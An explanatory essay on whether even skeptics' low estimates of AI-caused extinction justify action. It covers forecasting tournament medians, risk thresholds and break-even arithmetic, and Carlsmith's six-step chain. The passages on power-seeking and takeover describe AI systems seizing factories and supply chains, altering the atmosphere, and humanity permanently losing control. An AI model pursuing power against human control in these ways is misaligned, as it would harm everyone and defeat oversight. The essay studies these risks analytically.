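# Do even skeptics' low estimates of AI catastrophe justify action?

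## The claim, and what would make it true

P(doom) is a person's subjective probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. People who worry about such a disaster mostly fear that someone will turn a very powerful system into a weapon or that humans will lose control of one, as Scribner explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The best-known low figure comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within about two years. A skeptic, meaning someone who puts the chance of AI-caused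 extinction this century well below 1%, may take a figure like that as a reason to worry about something else. Others answer that even a fraction of one percent is far too high when everyone would die.

P(doom) reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment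 for superintelligence. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Apart from the size of its audience, little about Coxon's post was new. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with a nearly identical 2024 post by Jan Leike, who was then leaving OpenAI, and with a resignation from Anthropic in February 2026. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, and the resignation reached about a million. The article also cites a warning from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, who study how a belief can seem more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. True and false warnings both spread that way, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that the danger is real.

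Many people took the number as they would an engineer's risk estimate. Axios observed that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Winnerman (2026), in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, made the same comparison with cars. The plane comparison goes back at least to Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, who asked whether readers would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. They took their 10% from a 2022 survey of AI researchers. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, the typical answer in that survey was 5% for extinction or a similarly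 severe outcome, and 10% only when the question was specifically about humans losing control.

### The argument in two premises

Anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure needs little further persuasion that something should be done. It is a bolder claim that his figure is unnecessary, because even the low estimates are high enough to act on. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. The lowest serious estimate of the probability of disaster is at least *x*.
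2. The threshold for action is at most *x*.
3. So even the lowest serious estimate is high enough to act on.

The logic is sound as long as *x* refers to the same outcome over the same period in both premises. Most of the difficulty is in finding evidence for them, and each needs a quite different kind.

To support the premise about estimates, one needs a record of who has estimated what, and a rule for which estimates count as serious. Someone will always answer "zero", and if even one such answer counts, the premise is false. One also needs some reason to think the numbers track anything. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, denies that they do, contrasting the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on a century of aviation records, with p(doom), which is "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds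 that stating a probability implies an expertise that nobody has, since no field has a track record of predicting such an event. If they are right, the argument has no usable value for *x*. But an estimate of 0.38% would then be as much a hunch as one of 10%, so skeptics couldn't use it to reassure anyone.

The premise about the threshold requires no forecasting. One way to set the threshold is to look at how much risk governments tolerate from reactors, dams or aircraft. Another is to work out how much it would be worth paying to make the disaster less likely. These methods answer different questions and can give very different thresholds.

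In January 2026 the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell published a short version of the argument, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. Chappell reasons that we should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that we can't be confident humanity would long survive its arrival. Even a 1% chance of building such a technology within a decade, Chappell argues, is a credible near-term risk that calls for urgent research and precautions. That 1% is the chance that the technology arrives. The chance of extinction would be smaller unless arrival made extinction certain, so Chappell's figure can't be used as *x* when *x* is a probability of extinction. Chappell asserts that 1% is enough to justify action, without deriving that threshold from the cost of any particular precaution. The first reader to object argued that the chance of superintelligence in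 any given decade is far below 1%, and that even at 1% the work would be a poor investment, because plenty of people already do it and nobody can usefully research the safety of a technology that does not exist.

### What the numbers measure

A subjective probability is a degree of belief. Someone who puts an event at 10% regards it as about as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. A probability of human extinction can't be checked against past cases, as an airline's crash rate can. Subjective probabilities are still meaningful, since people bet, insure and invest on them every day, but two informed people can hold different ones without either having miscalculated. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, puts the risk at 10% to 20% and, as Scribner reports, calls all such figures a "wild guess".

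Much of the disagreement concerns the word "doom", which Coxon himself called "kind of silly" in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Some people use it to mean extinction, others the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control. The forecasting studies are more exact. The organizers of the 2022 tournament defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. In these studies, a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or more than 800 million people at today's population. An existential catastrophe is extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. That last definition comes from a 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which people with low estimates (the skeptics) worked with people who disagreed with them and had high ones (the concerned).

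Surveys of AI researchers have often used a looser phrase. One question in a 2023 survey, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher could answer 20% while expecting nobody to die. When Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", Benthall (2026) asked in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* what could possibly be similarly bad. It's a fair complaint. Extinction can't be more probable than a broader outcome that includes it, so a low estimate for extinction need not conflict with a high estimate for the broader outcome.

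The period matters as much as the outcome. Hubinger's figure covers ten years and the superforecasters' covers most of a century; both are cumulative risks, the chance that the event happens at some point in the period. An annual risk restates a cumulative one as an average chance per year. If the cumulative risk over *n* years is *p*, and every year is equally dangerous, the annual risk *a* satisfies

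(1 − *a*)ⁿ = 1 − *p*.

A risk of 10% over ten years comes to about 1.05% a year, and a risk of 1% over 75 years to about 0.013% a year, or one in 7,500. These figures assume for simplicity that the danger is the same every year, so they don't reflect the view of someone who expects no danger until AI systems reach a certain level and a great deal soon after.

Restating the period also makes the plane comparison fairer, because a passenger boards one flight, while Hubinger was talking about a decade. Someone who flew once a week for ten years, with a 10% chance of dying in a crash over the whole period, would face a risk of about one in 4,900 on each flight. That is much lower than one in ten, but still about 200 times the one in a million that *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives as a comfortable upper bound for a fatal crash caused by engine failure.

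### Two kinds of threshold

A risk limit is the highest risk at which a regulator allows an activity. People who say they'd never board the plane are applying their own limit. A regulator who finds a risk above the limit stops the activity or requires changes that bring the risk below it, and may not need to consider what the activity is worth.

A break-even probability is the lowest probability of disaster at which a given action is worth its cost. Suppose the action costs *C*, the disaster would destroy something worth *L*, and the action would remove a fraction *r* of the probability *p*. The expected benefit is *p* × *r* × *L*, which exceeds the cost whenever

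*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It falls as the action gets cheaper or more effective, and as the stakes rise. Each action has its own break-even probability, so there is no single one for AI risk.

The two kinds of threshold can be far apart, even for an ordinary flight. Take the one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash from engine failure, and suppose that the authorities would ground an aircraft type only if that risk passed one in 100,000. By that standard, the flight needs no further precautions. But US agencies will spend about $10 million or more to prevent one expected death, which economists call the value of a statistical life, so the loss of a plane with 150 people on board counts as $1.5 billion. If a pre-flight briefing costs $50 of the crew's time and removes a tenth of the risk, it breaks even at a crash probability of one in three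 million. The actual risk is three times that, so the briefing is worth holding. Pilots do train hard for emergencies that most of them will never face, and *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* observes that most people admire this and do not think the pilots gullible.

The mismatch can also run the other way. Suppose the risk rises to one in 50,000, which is over the supposed limit, and the only remedy is a redesign that costs $100,000 per flight. The expected loss is only $30,000 per flight, so the redesign isn't worth its price even if it removes the risk completely, but the authorities would still ground the plane.

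Both kinds of reasoning turn up in the debate about AI, often in the same conversation. The plane, the drug and the reactor are appeals to a limit. The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons from costs and benefits in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He says he is very uncertain about the size of the risk, but argues that if mathematicians could reduce it by 0.1%, the effort would surely be worthwhile, since the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the break-even point is the maximum probability of disaster that a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. Above that probability, it is better to give up the growth.

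Gowers's arithmetic is correct, but it starts from an assumed reduction in the risk rather than from the risk itself. Eight million people is 0.1% of everyone alive, so saving that many in expectation means lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, that is a hundredth of it. For someone who puts it at 0.38%, that is about a quarter, which is a lot to expect mathematicians to achieve. For someone who puts it below 0.1%, the reduction is impossible because it is larger than the risk.

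In *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* (April 2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley makes the related point that what counts is the probability of making a difference. In a Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises a reward so large that even a minute chance he is honest seems worth paying for. In Thornley's example, God will toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The probability of hell is 50%, but you should still keep your wallet, because the chance that the stranger can affect the toss is negligible. Thornley thinks the probability of making a difference is fairly high in the case of AI. One reader replied that work meant to avert disaster also carries some chance of causing it, in which case *r* could be negative.

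Claims about *r* are therefore as important as claims about *p*, and people state them much less often. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one that same September when he said that slowing down for even an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk" if developers used the time to advance alignment, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). A skeptic and an alarmed researcher could both accept that claim and still disagree about whether the reduction in risk justifies the delay.

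### A weak conclusion and a strong one

"High enough to act on" can mean two things. The weaker is that the risk warrants some action. The stronger is that disagreement about p(doom) is irrelevant to what should be done.

Chappell defends only the weak version, and says in a footnote that the precise form of the response remains open. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* comes closer to the strong version. It argues that the mere possibility of extinction should be enough, and calls talk about the precise p(doom) "distracting at best". People can easily slide from the weak version to the strong one, because once they agree that something must be done, they may feel that the argument about numbers is over.

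An action's break-even probability is the probability of catastrophe above which the action is worth taking. Suppose one person puts extinction this century at 0.4% and another puts it at 10%, and they are considering three actions that break even at 0.01%, 2% and 50%. Both should favor the first and reject the third, but they should disagree about the second. The weak conclusion, that even skeptics should support some action, needs just one action that breaks even below the lowest serious estimate. The strong conclusion, that everyone should support the same actions whatever their estimate, requires that no action under discussion breaks even between the lowest estimate and the highest.

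The actions under discussion in late 2026 vary widely. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. The downsides of these measures differ greatly, so a person can consistently support the standards and oppose the ban on the basis of a single estimate of extinction risk. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon's warning left out what anyone was supposed to do about it. Without a proposed action, readers can't weigh the probability of extinction against the downsides of acting.

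Some people reach the weak conclusion with a negligible p(doom). The computer scientist Cal Newport, for instance, does not believe that agents built on today's language models can create an existential risk on their own. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he nonetheless wants AI companies to stop developing agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He expects such agents to do serious harm well short of extinction, and thinks that abandoning them would cost the companies almost nothing in projected revenue. If he is right about the cost, the case for abandoning them doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, though a ban on superintelligence is harder to justify without that risk.

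## What superforecasters and expert panels estimate

The 0.38% figure comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Until then, people who wanted an estimate of extinction risk usually had to rely on one person's opinion. Many cited *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord gave unaligned AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within about a century. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, said the organizers wanted to know whether other specialists, and people with a proven forecasting record, would give similar estimates (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

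### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were superforecasters, who had earned the title in earlier tournaments by forecasting things like foreign elections and the price of gold, and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Williams reverses those numbers in a companion post. Williams must be right, because Hadshar also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI, so the "AI expert" medians come from a small group.

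Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team reviewed the other teams' conclusions and revised again. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing at every stage, and together they wrote more than five million words.

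Every participant answered questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also got a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. The organizers spent about six months on definitions because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered harms ranging from annoyance to extinction.

For the short-run questions, the organizers set aside money to pay accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, under which people maximize their expected payment by stating what they really believe. That can't work for questions about 2100, because few people care about ten dollars they might receive in 78 years, and nobody would be alive to be paid for correctly predicting extinction. For these questions the organizers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the superforecasters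 and the experts would say, and scored higher the closer they came. The organizers also gave cash prizes to people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

The headline numbers are only partly incentivized, although Hadshar describes the forecasts that way. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people were not paid for the accuracy of their own long-run probabilities, and that the tournament's report mainly uses those. The reciprocal score rewarded people for predicting others' opinions, whatever they reported as their own. The 0.38% is therefore the considered view of people with good records who did not stand to gain from its being right.

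### The medians

Hadshar gives these median forecasts for AI, with the number of people who answered in brackets:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dies within five years) | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction (population below 5,000) | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
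| | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.38%, so about half of them went lower, some much lower. The experts gave a probability of extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as the superforecasters did, and a probability of catastrophe nearly six times as high.

The superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of the extinction risk in the second half of the century. Their median estimate was 0.03%, or one in 3,300, by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. Quoting 0.38% as the risk for the next decade overstates their view by a factor of thousands, since their estimate for 2030 was one in a million. They also thought a catastrophe would usually stop short of extinction, since their 0.38% for extinction is about 18% of their 2.13% for catastrophe.

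The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 is about five times their estimate for nuclear war, 0.074%, and far above their 0.0043% for natural causes such as asteroids. However, they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, at 4% against 2.13%. They put the risk from all causes at 1% for extinction and 9% for catastrophe, while the experts put it at 6% and 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

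Superforecasters and experts gave nearly the same estimates of the risk from natural causes, for which the geological record provides past events to count. Karger takes this as a sign that experts don't simply exaggerate every danger. The groups disagreed about AI, which has no such record. Their agreement on natural causes doesn't show which group was right about AI, but it makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to one side's carelessness with small numbers.

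Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various dangers. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in the survey after the tournament, when they had to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on these dangers. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the time, but as a smaller problem than nuclear war overall. These answers can't show that respondents thought the money would be well spent, because they didn't have the option of keeping it.

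### Why the superforecasters' numbers were low

The teams' written explanations mix the views of superforecasters and experts, but they record the reasons for low estimates, which superforecasters tended to hold. Research assistants then condensed the explanations, so they partly determined which arguments were included.

Much of the case against extinction was logistical. To meet the tournament's definition, an AI would have to kill all but 5,000 people. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that perhaps ten thousand live in isolated tribes that don't need the outside world. An AI at war with humanity would be fighting governments and armies, and would gain nothing from hunting down villagers in Papua New Guinea. Another team said we wouldn't expect such an AI to exterminate raccoons either.

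This is a good argument against extinction by war. It is weaker if people die as a side effect of something else. One team imagined an AI that lowers atmospheric oxygen to stop metal from corroding, and another imagined one that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold. Living somewhere remote would not protect anyone in those cases. The argument also has little bearing on catastrophe, which can happen even if remote groups survive. It has no bearing on a permanent loss of human control, which the tournament did not cover. A reader of Hadshar's post asked why, and the reply was a guess that death tolls were easier to define.

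People with low estimates also thought that governments would regulate AI once it became dangerous, that nobody would give it nuclear weapons, and that several armed powers would try to stop a system that began seizing factories and supply chains. They added that AI could strengthen defenses as well as attacks, for example by speeding up work on vaccines. People with higher estimates replied that companies and armies would give AI control of important systems because it was more efficient, and that one careless developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

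A third argument was that sufficiently capable AI might not arrive in time. Existing methods might hit a limit, and earlier predictions of human-level AI had not come true. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried than most, recalled that many of the others suspected another round of hype. Yet the superforecasters' predictions of what AI would be able to do were not especially conservative. Their median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts. The two groups differed far more about the consequences. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

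A survey after the tournament makes it possible to estimate how much the timing mattered. The organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labor, had arrived by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with 0.225% without the assumption. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. If a single forecaster held both of the superforecasters' medians, their probability of AGI by 2070 could be 22.5% at most, because

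0.225% ≥ P(AGI by 2070) × 1%.

This calculation is rough because a group's median answers to different questions need not be consistent with one another, and the survey did not define extinction. Still, doubts about timing seem to account for a factor of about four, and most of the gap between the groups remains when both assume AGI. The typical superforecaster thought humanity would very probably survive the century even with AGI.

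Based on the survey, someone who trusts the superforecasters' judgment about the danger but now regards AGI by 2070 as nearly certain should use about 1% instead of 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives some reason to make that correction. It reports that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did on the questions that have since resolved.

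### Four months of argument

The organizers had hoped that debate would bring the superforecasters and AI experts closer together. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but it narrowed less in relative terms, with the experts' estimate going from twelve times the superforecasters' to eight times. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he puts little weight even on this narrowing, because too many other things were happening for the usual test of statistical significance to mean much.

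Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Overconfident people risk embarrassment when a forecast resolves in two years, but not when it resolves in 2100, and this applies to skeptics as well as believers in AI risk. Consistent with this, the strongest believers gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

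There may also be more mundane explanations. People argued in comment threads about dozens of questions at once, on teams of mostly anonymous strangers. McCluskey thought the discussions had nearly run out of substance after a couple of weeks, though they lasted almost three months. One participant remembered a teammate who said humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Karger, who read along as an administrator, saw some excellent exchanges and others that reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In one kind of exchange, an expert cited Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that it was just one philosopher's opinion, which was true but did not advance the discussion.

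The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration gave 22 people much more time to consider AI alone, but this doesn't seem to have resolved the disagreement. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the skeptics still put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the concerned group put it at 20%.

### Who took part, and who left

Neither group was a random sample. The organizers wrote to laboratories, companies, think tanks and their own professional contacts, and advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post called *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the gravest dangers. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert.

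About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to passages from the tournament's report that readers quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. A broader group of AI specialists might therefore have given a lower figure than 3%. Karger replies that the experts' forecasts resemble those from earlier surveys of specialists. This is only partly reassuring, because people who worry about AI may also be more willing to fill in surveys about it.

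Selection may also have raised the superforecasters' estimate. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they didn't think the dangers were real, and would rather do crossword puzzles or read. If many others stayed away for that reason, 0.38% is higher than what superforecasters in general believe. For an argument that starts from the lowest serious estimate, this possible bias matters more than any from the experts' meetups.

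The experts also dropped out at a much higher rate than the superforecasters, 51% compared with 19%. Karger doubts that this changed the final medians much, because the people who stayed barely changed their forecasts and those who left probably wouldn't have either. But he calls it a big problem for measuring how far debate changed people's minds, and so another reason not to read much into the experts' drop from 6% to 3%.

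### What a newer panel estimates

The tournament's forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The newest comparable figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the same institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the main results.

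Instead of asking for a single probability of an AI catastrophe, the institute asked for one under each of several scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians appear here beside those of the AI experts in 2022:

| AI experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
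|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, no scenario | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 2026 panel, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimated risk is five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Optimists and pessimists both attributed the difference to governments and everyone else having less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting first. Both the experts and the superforecasters saw a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

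The experts also estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. The superforecasters' medians from 2022 imply a share of about 24%, close to the experts' figure for slow progress.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts said 62% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies about a 35% chance by that date for the superforecasters. They mostly had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

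This 70% and the 0.38% are estimates for different events, so the gap between them is not a sign of growing alarm. A catastrophe in the tournament would have to kill more than 800 million people, whereas an event counts toward the 70% if it kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, even if nobody dies.

Other surveys use the word "catastrophic" for events between these extremes. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a panel of experts who gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. In that study, an outcome was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a "civilizational-scale" harm that nobody could measure. The superforecasters' 2022 median for catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01%, but they defined catastrophe differently, so the gap between the estimates doesn't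 show that either group was unreasonable.

### Whether the low estimate has risen since 2022

The published evidence doesn't show whether the superforecasters have since changed their estimates. The institute's summary of Wave 9 gives catastrophe medians only for the experts and no extinction medians, so it doesn't directly update the superforecasters' 2.13% or 0.38%. In May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, the institute asked a few of the tournament's participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts. They mostly didn't, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted in the comments on Hadshar's post, but that follow-up was small and is more than three years old.

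The experts' estimates, at least, show no rise. Someone who gives 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid, and a figure within that range for intermediate cases must have an overall estimate between 2% and 10%, which is below the 12% of 2022. But the two surveys reached different people, and the AI experts of 2022 were about 30 volunteers, many of them probably with ties to effective altruism. A change of panel could produce a fall like this even if no one had become less worried. The procedures also differed, since the tournament's participants debated for months and the panel's members answered a survey.

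The scenarios are the main reason the estimates are hard to compare, but they also help to interpret the older one. In 2022 the superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Their 2.13% estimate for catastrophe by 2100 was therefore, in effect, a forecast for a world without rapid progress this decade. It nearly matches the 2% that the 2026 experts gave for slow progress. How far the superforecasters' low figures still apply depends on how likely that world now is.

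## Estimates far below the median, and the effect of wording

Among the 88 superforecasters behind the 0.38% median, the highest estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. No estimate can exceed 100%, so the lowest nonzero one must have been about one in 100 billion or less. Some of those who answered exactly zero may have thought extinction impossible, while others may have rounded down a very small number.

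An invented example shows how a median can hide all this. Suppose nine people answer 0%, 0.0000001%, 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.38%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. The median is the fifth answer, 0.38%. It would be the same if the four lowest answers were all 0.3% or all zero, so it doesn't show whether the people below it nearly agree with it or dismiss the danger altogether. The mean is 4.9%, thirteen times the median, mostly because one person said 30%. It is no better a guide to the low answers, since changing the four lowest to 0.3% raises it only to 5.1%.

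A geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together and takes the root, is so sensitive to tiny numbers that a single zero makes the whole average zero, unless the analyst drops or replaces it. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried using estimates for other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids, supernovas and bioterrorism, as a benchmark for AI. The estimates ran from zero to 0.056%. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 0.00539%, or about one in 19,000, and their weighted geometric mean was 0.000365%, or about one in 274,000. The choice of average changed the answer by a factor of about 15. Freitas-Groff also noted that the benchmark may be unreliable because an AI can pursue goals and may therefore do more damage than an accident.

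The tournament's confidence intervals can also give a false impression of agreement. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader noted that the upper end of the 95% interval for the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from all causes was only twice the lower end. Another explained that such an interval covers uncertainty about the median superforecaster's answer. Its width depends on how many people answered and how closely their answers clustered around the median, so it can be narrow even when the highest answer is billions of times the lowest.

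Few AI experts gave estimates as low as the lowest superforecasters did. Apart from two outliers, the 29 experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty, although their estimates for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. The superforecasters agreed more closely about nuclear war than about AI. Most of them put the chance that nuclear war causes extinction by 2100 at around one in a thousand, and only one gave an answer near one in a trillion, so their very low estimates for AI don't seem to come just from a habit of giving very low estimates.

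### Thorstad's one in five million

It is easier to examine low estimates when the people who hold them have given reasons. The philosopher David Thorstad gave one of the lowest in a review of a report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's report concerned a single route to disaster, in which AI systems seek power in ways their developers did not intend until humanity permanently loses control. He divided this route into six steps, estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied. The reviewers then put their own numbers on the same steps. Here are Carlsmith's answers beside Thorstad's and those of another doubtful reviewer, Ben Garfinkel:

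| Step | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 30% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 50% | 30% |
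| Humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 30% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% |
| **Existential catastrophe by this route by 2070** | **5%** | **0.4%** | **0.00002%** |

Thorstad's total is about one in five million. Most of the difference from Carlsmith's total comes from two steps, the difficulty of making the systems safe and the permanent loss of control, on which their answers differ by a combined factor of 32,000. Doubts about the technology don't explain the gap, since Thorstad thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that such systems would be feasible by 2070. If Thorstad kept his other answers but accepted Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of safety, his total would rise to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000.

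Garfinkel reached 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median, through moderate doubts at each of six steps, none of which he gave less than 15%. An estimate as low as Thorstad's one in five million requires near certainty about at least one step. Thorstad was nearly certain that safety would not be the hard part, while every other reviewer who put a number on that step gave at least a 15% chance that it would be.

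Two of the most worried reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, objected to the method of multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps. People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, so a long chain can produce a low total even for someone who expects disaster. Six steps at 90% each come to only 53%. The objection is fair for Garfinkel's estimate, which is the product of many middling numbers. It matters less for Thorstad's, which would still be tiny with half as many steps.

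Some readers laughed at Thorstad's figure. Another defended very low probabilities in principle, pointing out that anyone who considers millions of distinct possibilities must give most of them a tiny probability. That is true of lottery tickets, but whether safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI is a yes-or-no question, and a person needs strong evidence to give either answer a probability of one in a thousand.

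Thorstad (2026) develops his doubts further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which examines the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power. He argues that the case for an AI takeover needs a strong version of this claim and that none of its leading defenses establishes one. If he is right, a major reason for high estimates disappears. But refuting an argument does not show that its conclusion is almost certainly false, and an estimate of one in five million requires something close to that. His estimate also covers only Carlsmith's route, so someone who accepted it could still worry about people using AI to build weapons.

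Even so, Thorstad's estimate would not fall in the lowest tenth of the superforecasters' answers, so at least eight or nine of the 88 must have gone lower. The comparison is rough, because he estimated the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, while they estimated the chance of extinction from any use of AI by 2100. But including every AI route to extinction and allowing thirty more years would normally raise their estimates, so the difference in the questions does little to explain why so many went below him.

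### LeCun's asteroid

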